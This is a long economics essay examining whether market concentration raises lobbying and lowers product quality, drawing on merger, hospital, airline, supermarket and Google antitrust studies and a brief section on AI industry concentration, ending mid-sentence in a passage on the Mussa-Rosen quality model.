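Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, suggested in 1914 that firms with market power would seek political power. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024) tested this in *Political Power and Market Power* by following the political spending of American companies before and after they merged.

In their model, a merger could increase the incentive to lobby. Suppose a product's price starts at £13 and falls by £1 for each unit sold, and each unit costs £1 to make. Two competing firms would each sell four units at £5 and earn £16. If a ban on imports raised what buyers will pay by £3 per unit, each firm would earn £25, so the ban would be worth £18 to the two together. If they had merged, their profit would rise from £36 to £56.25, so the ban would be worth £20.25. The ban is worth less to the separate firms because competition between them passes some of the benefit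 to buyers.

In data from 1999 to 2017, the companies involved in the average merger spent $70,000 to $180,000 more on lobbying every six months afterward, an increase of about 15% to 35%. They were also more likely to set up their first in-house lobbying team, and companies that had set one up lobbied in 87% of the remaining half-years. The increase was larger when the merging firms were large or in the same industry. Campaign contributions also rose, though the evidence for this was weaker.

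Cowgill and his co-authors found little increase in lobbying before mergers, which suggests that companies weren't lobbying mainly to get the mergers approved. Because ambitious firms might both merge and lobby more, they also used economy-wide merger waves, which affect some firms more than others, and still found that lobbying rose after mergers.

This evidence shows that growth raises spending on influence, but not that it raises influence itself. Lobbying seems to have only a small effect on which bills pass, at least in energy. Cowgill and his co-authors also cite a study that found no strong relationship between how concentrated an industry is and how concentrated its lobbying is.

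Kurz, who also argues that market power comes before political power, looks at a longer period. He notes that more than 2,000 American firms merged into 157 between 1895 and 1904. He estimates that monopoly profits reached 31% of corporate income before the First World War and have reached about 25% since 1981.

If size brings political influence and influence protects size, they reinforce each other. Suppose a firm gains ten points of market share by building a better product, and each point gained brings enough legal protection to add another 0.3 points. The firm then gains 3 more points, then 0.9, and so on, for a total of about 14.3. Political influence adds about 4.3 points to a gain that began with a better product.

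This loop makes the order of the premises hard to defend, because a firm that started with market power would also end up with friendly laws. The American dates also suggest that market power came first. Autor, Patterson and Van Reenen (2023), in *Local and National Concentration Trends in Jobs and Sales*, find that national concentration has risen sharply since the early 1980s, two decades before the surge in lobbying that Gutiérrez and Philippon describe. That surge may have prolonged the rise but can't have started it, though earlier, less visible influence might have.

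### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. It ranges from near 0, for a market with countless tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. A market split evenly among four pharmacies has an index of 4 × 25², or 2,500. If two of them merge, the index rises to 50² + 25² + 25², or 3,750. From 2010, American regulators called a market highly concentrated if its index was above 2,500, and in 2023 they lowered the threshold to 1,800.

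The answer depends on whether concentration is measured locally or nationally. Suppose ten towns of the same size each have one independent pharmacy. Each pharmacy has a local monopoly, so local concentration is 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, but it has only 10% of national sales, so national concentration is 1,000. If a chain then opens a branch in every town and takes half the customers, local concentration falls to 5,000 because people now have two pharmacies to choose from. National concentration rises to 2,750 because the chain has 50% of national sales and each independent has 5%.

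### Why the studies disagree

Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter (2021) found in *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration* that, across much of the American economy, concentration rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell within counties and, even faster, within postcodes. Industries with falling local concentration accounted for 78% of the employment they studied. The biggest firm in each industry contributed to both trends by opening branches in new places. When Walmart opened a store, the concentration index for discount department stores in that postcode fell by about 1,500 points and stayed lower for at least seven years.

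Other data give different answers:

| Study | How it defines a market | National concentration | Local concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues | Narrow industry, by postcode | Up | Down |
| Benkard and colleagues | Products that buyers treat as alternatives, by state or group of states | Down | Down |
| Autor and colleagues | Industry, by county | Up | Up for sales, down for jobs |
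| Smith and Ocampo | Retail products | Up | Up |

In *Concentration in Product Markets*, Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang (2021) used an annual survey of about 25,000 Americans on which brands they buy. Official industry categories group goods by how firms make them, so soda cans share a category with paint cans and not with plastic soda bottles. Benkard and colleagues instead grouped goods by what buyers could choose between. Under this grouping, the concentration index for the median market fell from 2,362 in 1994 to 2,045 in 2019, and the share of markets above 2,500 fell from 44.4% to 36.6%.

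Concentration rose only when markets were combined into broad sectors. The paper's explanation is that large firms moved into each other's markets, as when Unilever and Procter & Gamble came to compete across many kinds of cleaning product. The survey covers consumer products, so it can't show what happened in markets such as steel or industrial chemicals, and it doesn't record how much each person buys. By the 2023 standard, the median market is still highly concentrated.

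Autor and colleagues found that sales became more concentrated within counties between 1992 and 2017, while employment became 5% less concentrated. Employment concentration fell because jobs moved from concentrated industries such as steel mills to less concentrated ones such as hair salons. The typical industry still became more concentrated, and if each industry had kept its 1992 share of jobs, local employment concentration would have risen by about 9%.

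The conflict is sharpest in retail. Smith and Ocampo (2025), in *The Evolution of US Retail Concentration*, found that local and national concentration rose together. In a summary for ProMarket, they report that the national index for retail more than tripled. The results probably conflict because Smith and Ocampo compared sales of the same product in every kind of shop. If Walmart takes a grocer's customers, their measure of food sales reflects the change, but an index for discount department stores doesn't, because the grocer was never in that category. The product-level measure is more useful for shoppers.

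This evidence doesn't settle whether Americans have less choice overall, but it weakens premise 4, which would predict rising concentration in most markets that buyers use. It is less of a problem for the claim that size brings influence. A chain that faces a rival in every town may have little power over prices but still have half of national sales and a large lobbying office in Washington.

### Firms that grow without help

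Large firms may simply be cheaper to run or better at what they do. A company that spends £100 million on software must recover £100 from each customer if it has a million customers, but only £5 if it has 20 million. As fixed costs grow, markets can support fewer firms, though buyers may still gain from the lower cost per customer. The superstar firms that may have lowered labour's share of income could have grown this way.

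The rise in concentration also began long before recent politics. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, found a persistent increase over the past century, stronger in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s and in services, retail and wholesale afterwards. According to Chicago Booth, the top 1% of American companies now hold 90% of corporate assets, up from 70% in the 1930s. Industries where concentration rose more also spent more on technology and fixed costs, and their output grew faster, whereas firms that merely kept rivals out would be more likely to restrict output.

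The middle of the century fits premise 4 poorly. Kurz describes those decades as a time of tough antitrust enforcement and shared prosperity, yet the largest companies' share of all business kept growing. These figures don't measure shares of particular markets, though, and a firm can grow by entering many markets without dominating any.

Comparison with Europe suggests that scale explains only part of the rise in American markups. Gutiérrez and Philippon estimate that, after the cost of capital, average markups rose by 3.4 percentage points of sales in the United States and by 0.9 in Europe, where firms had the same technology. If technology caused all of the European rise and added the same amount in the United States, it would explain about a quarter of the American rise. The true share is probably higher, because Europe's reforms were pushing markups down at the same time. Scale and policy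 both seem to matter, and policy can determine whether a firm that wins on efficiency later faces a challenger.

### AI as a test

If scale is the main cause of market concentration, the AI industry should concentrate even without political help. Laye points out that training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and large private datasets, and that a few firms control a growing share of both. More users bring more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. Businesses that have built their systems around one company's model also complain that switching is expensive.

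Laye also thinks the firms shape the rules in their own favor. He argues that lawmakers who don't understand AI ask the largest developers for advice, and the resulting safeguards keep smaller rivals out. But he recalls that the firms lobbying for lighter rules at policy meetings were always the largest ones. If regulation protects them, they have little reason to oppose it. They may want rules only if they can write them, or they may disagree with one another.

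In the 2026 midterms, Anthropic, a large AI developer, backed stronger safeguards, while Andreessen and Horowitz, whose firm invests in start-ups, backed light regulation. This split is what one would expect if safeguards burden small firms most, but also if Anthropic believes AI is dangerous. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, funded the side that wanted light regulation, which is some evidence against the first explanation because OpenAI is also a large developer.

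Whether safeguards keep out new companies also depends on how legislators draft them. New York's RAISE Act applies to large developers, so a small start-up doesn't face the kind of fixed cost that caused the small food company in the example above to fail.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, work against concentration. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released one called R1 that came close to the best American reasoning models of the time. A firm that builds on such a model avoids the cost of training its own, though it still has to pay for the chips to run the model. Many firms could therefore compete to sell AI services while the supply of chips and data centres stays concentrated.

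Enforcement has also become tougher than Gutiérrez and Philippon's count suggests. When the Federal Trade Commission investigated Google in the early 2010s, it received more than 13 letters from members of Congress. In one, Jared Polis warned that action against Google could lead Congress to weaken the commission's powers. The commission closed its investigation of Google's search practices in 2013 without suing. The letters may have influenced that decision, or the commission's lawyers may have thought the case was weak.

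The Department of Justice sued Google in 2020, and in 2024 a federal judge ruled that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he barred it from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its AI app, Gemini. He let it keep its Chrome browser and continue paying other companies to feature its products, partly because he thought AI companies had become serious competitors to search engines.

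## Does market concentration lower product quality?

According to premise 5, a firm without serious rivals lets its products get worse. It is less obvious why a firm would do this than why it would charge more. Buyers pay more for better products, and a monopolist keeps the extra money, so it has a reason to make any improvement that raises its income by more than it costs. Economists have a good theory of when this reasoning fails, but the theory doesn't imply that monopoly always lowers quality.

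### Which buyer sets the quality

Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, showed that a monopolist who charges everyone the same price sets quality by what the marginal buyer, who would stop buying if the price rose a little, would pay for it. Everyone else would have paid more than the price anyway, so the monopolist can't tell from the price how much they care about quality.

Suppose a firm has two customers, A and B, can make its product for nothing, and must charge both the same price. A values the product at 10 and B values it at 8. The firm does best by charging 8, selling to both and earning 16. An upgrade would cost 2 a unit and be worth 6 to A but only 1 to B. If the firm upgrades and keeps both customers, it can charge at most 9, and it earns 18 − 4 = 14. If it upgrades and sells only to A, it can charge 16, and it earns 16 − 2 = 14. So it doesn't make the upgrade,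 although the upgrade is worth 7 to the two customers and would cost only 4.

The firm can also supply an upgrade that is worth less than it costs. Suppose a different upgrade costs 1.5 a unit and is worth nothing to A and 2 to B. Both customers would then value the product at 10, so the firm would charge 10 and earn 20 − 3 = 17, more than the 16 it earns without the upgrade. The upgrade costs 3 in total and is worth 2. The firm gains 1, and A pays 2 more for no benefit.

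In general, let P(q, s) be the highest price at which the firm can sell q units of quality s. For a small improvement in quality:

Firm's extra revenue = q × ∂P(q, s)/∂s

Value to buyers = ∫₀^q ∂P(x, s)/∂s dx

If a monopolist charges everyone the same price, it can raise that price for better quality without losing buyers only by as much as the marginal buyer, the one barely willing to buy, would pay for the improvement. The total value to buyers depends on what each of them would pay. For a given number of buyers, quality is therefore too low when the average buyer cares about it more than the marginal buyer does, and too high when the average buyer cares less. A monopolist also sells to fewer people than competing firms would, which changes who the marginal buyer is, so the overall effect of monopoly on quality can go either way.

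The firm can avoid the first mistake by selling two versions, the basic one at 8 and the upgraded one at 14. A would gain 2 from either, so a tiny discount on the upgraded version would lead A to choose it, and the firm would earn about 8 + 14 − 2 = 20. But the firm could then earn more by making the basic version worse. If it removed a feature worth 2 to A and nothing to B, A would gain nothing from the basic version at 8, and the firm could charge A 16 for the upgraded one. IBM did something similar in 1990, when it sold a cheaper laser printer with added chips that halved its speed.

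Competition limits such tricks and also changes which customers a firm worries about losing. A firm with rivals worries about customers who might switch, and these may be the fussiest ones, while a monopolist worries only about customers who might go without the product. If the fussy customers need the product, they are the last to go without it, so the monopolist can ignore their opinions.

Price regulation doesn't solve the problem, because a firm that can't raise its price can still cut its quality. A regulator setting quality directly would need to know how much the average buyer values it, which can't be learned from market prices. Spence suggested that capping the firm's return on its capital may work better. Such a cap gives the firm a reason to buy more equipment, which better quality often requires.

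### Hospitals and nursing homes

Health care is a good place to test premise 5 because hospitals record deaths and readmissions, which measure quality better than opinions do. The theory is also simplest where the government fixes treatment prices. Hospitals can then attract patients only by offering better care, so competition should raise quality.

In England, a 2006 reform encouraged National Health Service hospitals to compete for patients at government-set prices. *Death by Market Power* (2013), by Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper, compared hospitals with many nearby rivals to hospitals with few, before and after the reform. Patients in the more competitive areas became less likely to die and had shorter stays, and their treatment cost no more. Critics of such research object that it relies on heart attack deaths, since heart attack patients go wherever the ambulance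 takes them. Defenders reply that these deaths show how well a hospital is run overall.

American hospitals negotiate prices with private insurers, so they compete on price as well as quality. Beaulieu, Dafny and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions*, compared 246 hospitals that another hospital or hospital system bought between 2009 and 2013 with 1,986 that weren't bought. They used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change at the comparison hospitals from the change at the acquired ones. For example, if patients' ratings rose by one point at the acquired hospitals and by three points elsewhere, the estimated effect would be minus two points.

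Patients' experience got modestly worse after hospitals were acquired, by 0.17 standard deviations, equivalent to a hospital falling from the 50th percentile to the 41st. Readmissions and deaths didn't change significantly. Acquired hospitals improved on measures such as giving the right drugs on time, but the improvement began before the acquisitions, so Beaulieu and colleagues couldn't attribute it to the change in ownership.

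This mildly supports premise 5. According to Harvard Medical School, earlier studies had found that hospital mergers raise prices, and supporters often justified the mergers by promising better care. So patients or their insurers seem to have paid more for care that was no better. But many buyers may not have owned a hospital near the one they bought, in which case the purchase didn't reduce patients' choice. The study is therefore better evidence about large hospital systems than about local monopolies.

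Private equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and try to sell them at a profit within several years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that private equity ownership of nursing homes raised short-stay patients' mortality by 11%. If 17 of every 100 such patients would otherwise have died during their stay or in the next 90 days, about 19 would die in a home that private equity owned. An earlier version, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients*, estimated a 10% increase, or 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years.

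A simple comparison would have hidden the additional deaths, because the private equity nursing homes took in healthier patients. To account for this, Gupta and colleagues used an instrumental variable based on distance. People tend to choose a home near where they live, so whether a private equity firm owns the nearest one affects where they go but should have little to do with how ill they are. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also fell at the private equity homes, which helps to explain the deaths.

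None of this shows that concentration kills patients. Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021) explains that the data include many other for-profit homes and many chains, so the researchers could separate the effect of private equity from the effects of seeking a profit and belonging to a chain. They isolated the effect of a type of owner, which doesn't require a concentrated market, since a town could have ten nursing homes with ten different private equity owners.

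Concentration may still determine how private equity owners behave. Ashvin Gandhi, YoungJun Song and Prabhava Upadrashta found in *Private Equity, Consumers, and Competition* that private equity firms tended to increase staffing after buying nursing homes in highly competitive markets and to cut it in less competitive ones. This is better evidence for premise 5 than the mortality figures because it compares the same kind of owner under different levels of competition.

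### Empty shelves

A supermarket's quality depends partly on whether it keeps items in stock. Matsa (2011), in *Competition and Product Quality in the Supermarket Industry*, measured this with the records behind the US Consumer Price Index. The government staff who visit shops to record prices also record when an item is out of stock. Shops that faced more competition had fewer items out of stock, and competition from Walmart cut the number by about a third at large chains.

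Prices didn't respond to competition in the same way in *The Competitive Effects of Entry* (Arcidiacono, Ellickson and colleagues, 2019), which followed weekly grocery sales for eleven years. When a Walmart Supercenter opened within a mile of a supermarket, the supermarket's revenue fell by 16%, but its prices didn't change. Judging by prices alone, the competition did nothing for the supermarket's remaining customers. The two studies use different data, but a plausible explanation for both results is that chains set prices for whole regions while each store's manager controls the shelves.

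Debt can also lower product quality. According to Matsa's *Running on Empty* (2011), supermarkets that took on heavy debt ran out of products more often, apparently because they were saving cash to pay their lenders. Firms often borrow to buy their rivals, so when a study finds worse products after a merger, the cause could be the debt, the lost competition or both.

Randomised experiments avoid this confusion, but they are rare because researchers can't usually decide where firms open. Busso and Galiani ran one in the Dominican Republic for *The Causal Effect of Competition on Prices and Quality*, using a welfare programme that gave poor families money to spend at approved grocery shops. They randomised the entry of 61 new shops across 72 local markets. Six months later, prices had fallen by 2% to 6%, and customers reported better service. The evidence on quality is weaker than the evidence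 on prices, because the 2014 version of the paper reported no change in product or service quality.

### Late flights

Airlines must report their delays to the US government, so their punctuality is easy to compare. Michael Mazzeo found in *Competition and Service Quality in the U.S. Airline Industry* (2003) that delays in 2000 were longer and more common on routes where only one airline flew direct.

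However, concentration at an airport can reduce delays. Each extra flight at a busy hour delays the others, and an airline that runs most of the flights mainly delays its own, so it has more reason to limit them. Christopher Mayer and Todd Sinai found in a 2003 study of air traffic congestion that delays were shorter at more concentrated airports, other things equal.

New competition doesn't always improve quality either. In *Do Incumbents Improve Service Quality in Response to Entry?*, Jeffrey Prince and Daniel Simon (2015) found that established airlines became less punctual when Southwest Airlines entered their routes, and even when it only threatened to. The most likely explanation is that they cut costs to match Southwest's low fares. Their 2017 study of five US airline mergers found some evidence that the merged airlines became less punctual at first, but in the long run their punctuality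 did not worsen and often improved.

Yongmin Chen and Philip Gayle's *Mergers and Product Quality* (2019) provides the most useful comparison. It covers Delta's merger with Northwest and United's with Continental, and measures quality by how directly an airline's routes took passengers to their destination. After each merger, quality rose on routes where the two airlines hadn't competed and fell on routes where they had. A merger can therefore make a firm more efficient but less careful about quality, and the average over all its routes may hide both effects.

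### Mergers in general

Merged firms don't always raise prices or cut quality. *The Real Product Market Impact of Mergers* (Sheen, 2014) tracked the quality and price of goods sold by merging firms. When two competitors merged, their products became more alike in quality over two to three years, and their prices fell relative to other firms' prices. Sheen attributes this to the merged firms cutting their costs. Convergence in quality could help some buyers and hurt others. If one firm's toasters scored 80 in tests and the other's scored 60, and both ended up at 70, people who had bought the worse toaster would get a better one, but people who wanted the 80-point toaster could no longer buy it.

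These findings cover only mergers that went ahead. If regulators block the mergers most likely to hurt buyers, and firms don't propose some others they expect to be blocked, the completed mergers will look less harmful than mergers in general would.

Antitrust officials long paid little attention to quality. The American merger guidelines of 1992 covered it in one sentence of a footnote, according to the evidence review *Nonprice Effects of Mergers*. The review also found that average effects vary so much that harm to quality may matter more than the effect on price in particular cases. A later review by Haucap and Stiebale covers product variety and quality, but much of it is about innovation and firms that buy potential competitors.

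Mergers can stop new products from being developed, a harm that studies of existing products would miss. *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), by Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma, examines drug companies that bought other firms' unfinished drugs. The buyers were less likely to continue developing a drug if it would have competed with one they already sold, especially if they faced little other competition. The paper estimates that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in its sample served to shut down a rival project.

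### Google's test of worse search results

In 2020, Google tested what would happen if its search results got worse. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2024), it weakened large parts of its ranking system for about three months, which lowered its internal quality score by one point. Removing all of Wikipedia from the search engine would lower the score by about half a point. Google's worldwide search revenue fell by only 0.66% to 0.99%.

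Judge Amit Mehta concluded that Google could make its search engine significantly worse without losing significant revenue. This ability is close to the definition of market power. But if worse results lost Google even 1% of its search revenue, about $1 billion a year at the time, they would have paid off only if they saved or earned more than that. A Google executive also testified that a bigger drop in quality might cost disproportionately more, and people who tolerate bad results for three months might not tolerate them for three years.

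An outside experiment found much the same on a different search engine. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,354 desktop users and paid some of the Google users to switch to Microsoft's Bing for two weeks. For some of those who switched, a browser extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results, so that the least relevant link came first. They rated Bing lower, but few stopped using it. The extension reduced Bing's market share by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, which could be chance, though the true loss could be as large as nine points.

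So Google had the power to sell a worse product, but it isn't clear that it used that power on the people who search. Mehta found that people in the industry widely regard Google's search engine as the best in the United States, though Bing is about as good on desktop computers. Google also kept improving its search engine. In 2017 it discovered that Bing's first result arrived sooner 98% of the time and successfully worked to speed up its own, which suggests that even a small rival can put some pressure on a dominant company.

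Google faced less pressure to compete on privacy. It decided to keep users' data for 18 months, although 74% of the users it surveyed wanted less than a year. DuckDuckGo, a small competitor, doesn't track users' sessions. When DuckDuckGo attracted attention for its privacy in 2019, a Google executive wrote that the noise did not by itself mean that Google needed to change its product. Google argues that the data make its results better, so this may be a trade-off between two kinds of quality. Users who prefer privacy can switch to DuckDuckGo, but they have to give up Google's results.

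Advertisers have a clearer complaint. A U.S. Department of Justice slide from *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* quotes Judge Mehta's finding that Google charged them more than a competitive price and that its text adverts became worse. Google gave advertisers less information about the searches that triggered their adverts, and it no longer let them opt out of showing adverts on searches similar to the ones they chose.

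### Why people stay with Google

Premise 5 assumes that buyers with no alternative must accept whatever they get. Google's users have alternatives such as Bing, but most think they don't want them. When Allcott and colleagues asked Google users to choose a default search engine, only 1.2% chose Bing. When they offered $10 to try Bing for two weeks, 58% accepted, and a third of those kept it after the payment ended. Two thirds of those who chose to keep it said it was better than they had expected.

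This suggests that part of Google's market share comes from a wrong belief about Bing. Allcott and colleagues estimate that if people had correct beliefs, paid attention and could switch without effort, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24%. Google would still have most of the market, because most people prefer it. The sample was richer and better educated than the American population and included no mobile users, for whom switching may be harder. Three of the study's five economists had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had been a consultant for Google in lawsuits.

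The experiment also shows that less concentration can make people worse off. If every browser started with Bing as its default, Bing's share would rise by an estimated 39 percentage points, but users would lose an average of $73 a year, since many who strongly prefer Google would never get round to switching back. A better policy would be to start people on Bing and ask them to choose later, which would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users about as well off as before.

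Besides banning exclusive deals, Mehta's *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) requires Google to share some of its search index and its data on users' behaviour with qualified competitors, and to sell them search results while they build their own systems. The judgment lasts six years. Allcott and colleagues estimate that Google's data would raise the share of Bing's results that people click on only from 23.5% to 24.8%, although they call this the most speculative part of their work.

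Mehta decided against making Google offer users a choice of search engine, which fits the experiment. He also decided against making Google restore advertisers' control over matching or share more detailed data on searches, so the two quality problems he identified in 2024 mostly remain.

Both sides have appealed. Google says it won "fair and square" because Apple and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, chose the search engine that gave their users the best experience, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) argues that Mehta should have considered whether restoring competition required a ban on paying to be the default. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both asked the court to hear the appeals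 as early as 9 December 2026.

In a separate case about the tools websites and advertisers use to trade online adverts, Judge Leonie Brinkema declined in September 2026 to break up Google's business. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, argues that neither judge took away the means Google had used to break the law. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases. Even he says Google first won the search market by making a better product.

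### Doctorow's account of platform decline

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology critic, is the best-known defender of something like premise 5. He calls the decline of online platforms "enshittification", a word he coined in 2022 and used as the title of a 2025 book. In his account, a platform treats its users well until it is hard for them to leave. It then treats them worse to please business customers, such as advertisers and sellers. Once those customers also depend on the platform, it keeps most of the value for its owners.

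Doctorow thinks four things used to stop this: competition, regulation, software that let people take their data and contacts elsewhere, and skilled employees who could refuse to do harmful work. He also argues that a handful of big companies can capture a regulator more easily than a hundred small ones, because they can agree on what to ask for. In his account, consolidation comes before regulatory capture, which is the reverse of premise 4.

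Google fits the last stage of Doctorow's account better than the middle one. Advertisers got less and paid more, as he would predict, but the court found no general decline in the search results. Allcott and colleagues found that switching search engines took negligible effort, and that people stayed with Google because they weren't paying attention or underestimated Bing. Lock-in is probably stronger on social networks, where leaving means losing touch with people.

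Many people believe search results have got worse, and there is some evidence for it. In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Janek Bevendorff and colleagues monitored the results of 7,392 searches for product reviews for a year. The highest-ranked pages tended to have more links that earn their owners a commission and showed signs of lower-quality writing. But the same was true on Bing and DuckDuckGo, which have far smaller market shares. Spam written to fool search engines explains this better than monopoly does.

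Amazon may be a better example than Google because it allegedly made its search results worse, while Google only tested doing so. The Federal Trade Commission alleged in its 2023 lawsuit that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, told staff to accept more irrelevant adverts in the shop's search results because the adverts brought in more money than Amazon lost in sales.

Facebook's adverts seem to have hurt users less than one might expect. Facebook had kept a small random group of users free of adverts for years. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2024) asked about 53,000 users how much they would want to be paid to give up Facebook for a month. Users gave similar answers whether or not they saw adverts. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, and the experiment measured only the effect of adverts, not of other changes to what users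 see.

Doctorow's account is persuasive about motives, but he chose his examples because they got worse, so they can't show how common the pattern is. Nobody seems to have run a fair test, which would mean listing all the large platforms in some past year, measuring their quality every year since, and checking whether it fell more at the ones that gained market share.

### Products that seem better than they are

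Quality can also fall without buyers noticing. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (2025), by Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors, models an online platform that offers products to a user who learns only slowly how good they are. Some products are "glossy", meaning they seem better than they are. With enough data on other customers, the platform can identify these products, but the user can't.

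Suppose a platform can offer a plain blender that looks worth £50 and is, or a shiny one that looks worth £60 but is worth only £30 because its motor is weak. If the weak motor fails in the first week, buyers learn quickly, and the platform earns more by recommending the plain blender. If it takes three years to fail, the platform can charge up to £60 for the shiny one and move on to other products that look better than they are before the buyer finds out. In the model, AI helps users when they discover such flaws quickly and hurts them when discovery is slow. A wider choice of products can leave users worse off, because it gives the platform more of these misleading products to offer.

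The theory doesn't depend on consolidation the way premise 5 does. An honest rival would win customers only if they could tell it was honest, and slow learning makes that hard. But a platform with millions of users can learn more from its customers' purchases than a small shop can. The theory also implies that reviews written on the day of delivery could improve while the products got worse.

### Has quality fallen?

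Most evidence on quality over time covers durable goods. In a 2016 study for the German environment agency, the Öko-Institut and the University of Bonn examined why people replace household appliances. The share of large appliances that owners replaced within five years because of a defect rose from 3.5% in 2004 to 8.3% in 2012. That is a deterioration, although more than 90% still avoided an early breakdown.

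A study of Norwegian households by Kamila Krych and Johan Pettersen (2025) suggests that heavier use explains part of the decline in appliance lifetimes. Washing machines used to last about 19 years and now last about 11, but families also wash clothes much more often. Oven lifetimes fell too, while those of other large appliances changed little. If a lack of competition were leading every appliance maker to cut corners, lifetimes should have fallen more widely.

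Theory doesn't clearly predict that a monopolist will make products that wear out sooner. Suppose people will pay £1 for every thousand hours of light, a thousand-hour bulb costs 20p to make, and a two-thousand-hour bulb costs 30p. The firm makes £1.60 profit on two short-lived bulbs and £1.70 on one long-lived bulb, so even a monopolist would make the long-lived one. The economist Peter Swan made this argument in 1970. It fails if buyers can't tell how long a bulb will last, because they won't pay extra for a longer-lasting one.

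A light bulb cartel did the opposite of what Swan's theory would suggest. In 1924 the world's main manufacturers, including Osram and Philips, formed the Phoebus cartel, which set a standard life of 1,000 hours and fined members whose bulbs lasted much longer. Many bulbs had previously lasted 1,500 hours or more. The cartel could argue that longer-lasting bulbs give less light for the same electricity, and in 1951 a British government commission accepted that 1,000 hours was a reasonable compromise. But the cartel wouldn't have needed the fines if buyers had wanted 1,000-hour bulbs.

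Cars have improved. The average car on American roads was about 8 years old in 1995 and almost 13 in 2025, partly because cars last longer and partly because new ones have become expensive. Deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from 5.5 in 1966 to about 1.3 in 2023. Better roads and medicine helped, but the US road safety agency estimates that safety technology alone cut the risk of dying in a vehicle by 56% between 1960 and 2012. Laws that required seat belts and airbags in every car contributed to these improvements, and competition from Japanese carmakers may have too.

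Satisfaction surveys show no steady trend. The American Customer Satisfaction Index, which is based on interviews with customers of hundreds of companies, was 74.8 out of 100 in 1994, fell to about 73 in 2022, and was back in the high 70s in 2024. But customers judge a product against what they expect from it, so people used to phones that work everywhere may be less happy with a good phone than their parents were with a bad one.

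Satisfaction scores are more useful for comparing companies in the same year. Lopo Rego, Neil Morgan and Claes Fornell (2013) used them to study about 200 companies, most of them American, and found that firms with a larger market share tended to have less satisfied customers later. This fits premise 5, but it could also happen because larger firms serve people with more varied tastes. A national restaurant chain, for example, can't suit all its customers as well as a restaurant with one kind of customer can.

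Official price statistics are supposed to adjust for quality, so they might show whether products are getting worse. If a laptop's price rises from £500 to £550 and statisticians judge the new model 10% better, they record no increase. In 1996, a commission appointed by the US Senate concluded that the US consumer price index overstated inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year, more than half of it because the index missed improvements and new products. This suggests that quality had been rising faster than the statistics showed.

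The statistics can miss a decline just as easily. Price collectors notice when a bag of crisps gets smaller, because they record its weight. They are less likely to notice when a £100 hotel room no longer comes with daily cleaning. If guests valued the cleaning at £10, they are now paying £100 for what used to cost £90, an effective price rise of about 11%, but the index shows no change. Such cuts are easiest to hide in services, and many of the markets that premise 5 is about are service markets, including hospitals, airlines and online platforms.

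## Other ways inequality, corruption and automation affect quality

Products can get worse without anyone buying a law or merging two firms. A firm may make its cheap version worse because some of its customers have become richer, a bribed inspector may approve a building that later collapses, and a company may replace its staff with a machine that does the job badly. Each of these depends on fewer of the five premises than the whole argument. But inequality and automation can also improve products, often for different buyers than those who lose.

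### Spoiling the cheap version

A firm that sells two versions of a product can earn more by deliberately making the cheaper one worse, as IBM did with its laser printer. Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, worked out how much a monopolist will lower the quality of the cheaper version.

Suppose a monopolist has two equally large groups of customers, and each customer buys at most one unit. A customer values a product of quality q at θq, where θ is the customer's taste for quality, which is 4 in the poorer group and 5 in the richer one. (Mussa and Rosen treat θ as a matter of taste, but suggest that differences in income would lead to similar results.) A unit of quality q costs q²/2 to make, so the extra cost of improving it is q per unit of quality. Improving the product is worthwhile until this extra cost reaches the buyer's θ, so the efficient qualities are 4 and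 5. Competing firms would sell them at cost, for 8 and 12.5.

Poorer customers would pay at most 16 for the basic version, and richer customers at most 25 for the better one. But if the monopolist charged those prices, a richer customer would gain nothing from the better version and 5 × 4 − 16 = 4 from the basic one. To stop richer customers trading down, the monopolist has to cut the price of the better version to 21.

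The firm can earn more by making the basic version worse. If it lowers the quality to 3 and the price to 12, poorer customers still break even, but a richer customer would now gain only 3 by buying the basic version, so the firm can charge 22 for the better one.

| Seller and tastes | Basic version: quality, price | Better version: quality, price | Profit per pair of customers |
|---|---|---|---|
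| Competing firms, tastes of 4 and 5 | 4, at 8 | 5, at 12.5 | 0 |
| Monopolist that keeps the efficient qualities | 4, at 16 | 5, at 21 | 16.5 |
| Monopolist that spoils the basic version | 3, at 12 | 5, at 22 | 17 |
| The same monopolist, tastes of 4 and 6 | 2, at 8 | 6, at 32 | 20 |

In the last row, a wider gap lowers the quality available to poorer customers from 3 to 2, even though their taste is the same as before and nobody has taken any money from them. The richer customers always get the efficient quality. With tastes of 4 and 8, the basic version would disappear.

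In general, the monopolist chooses

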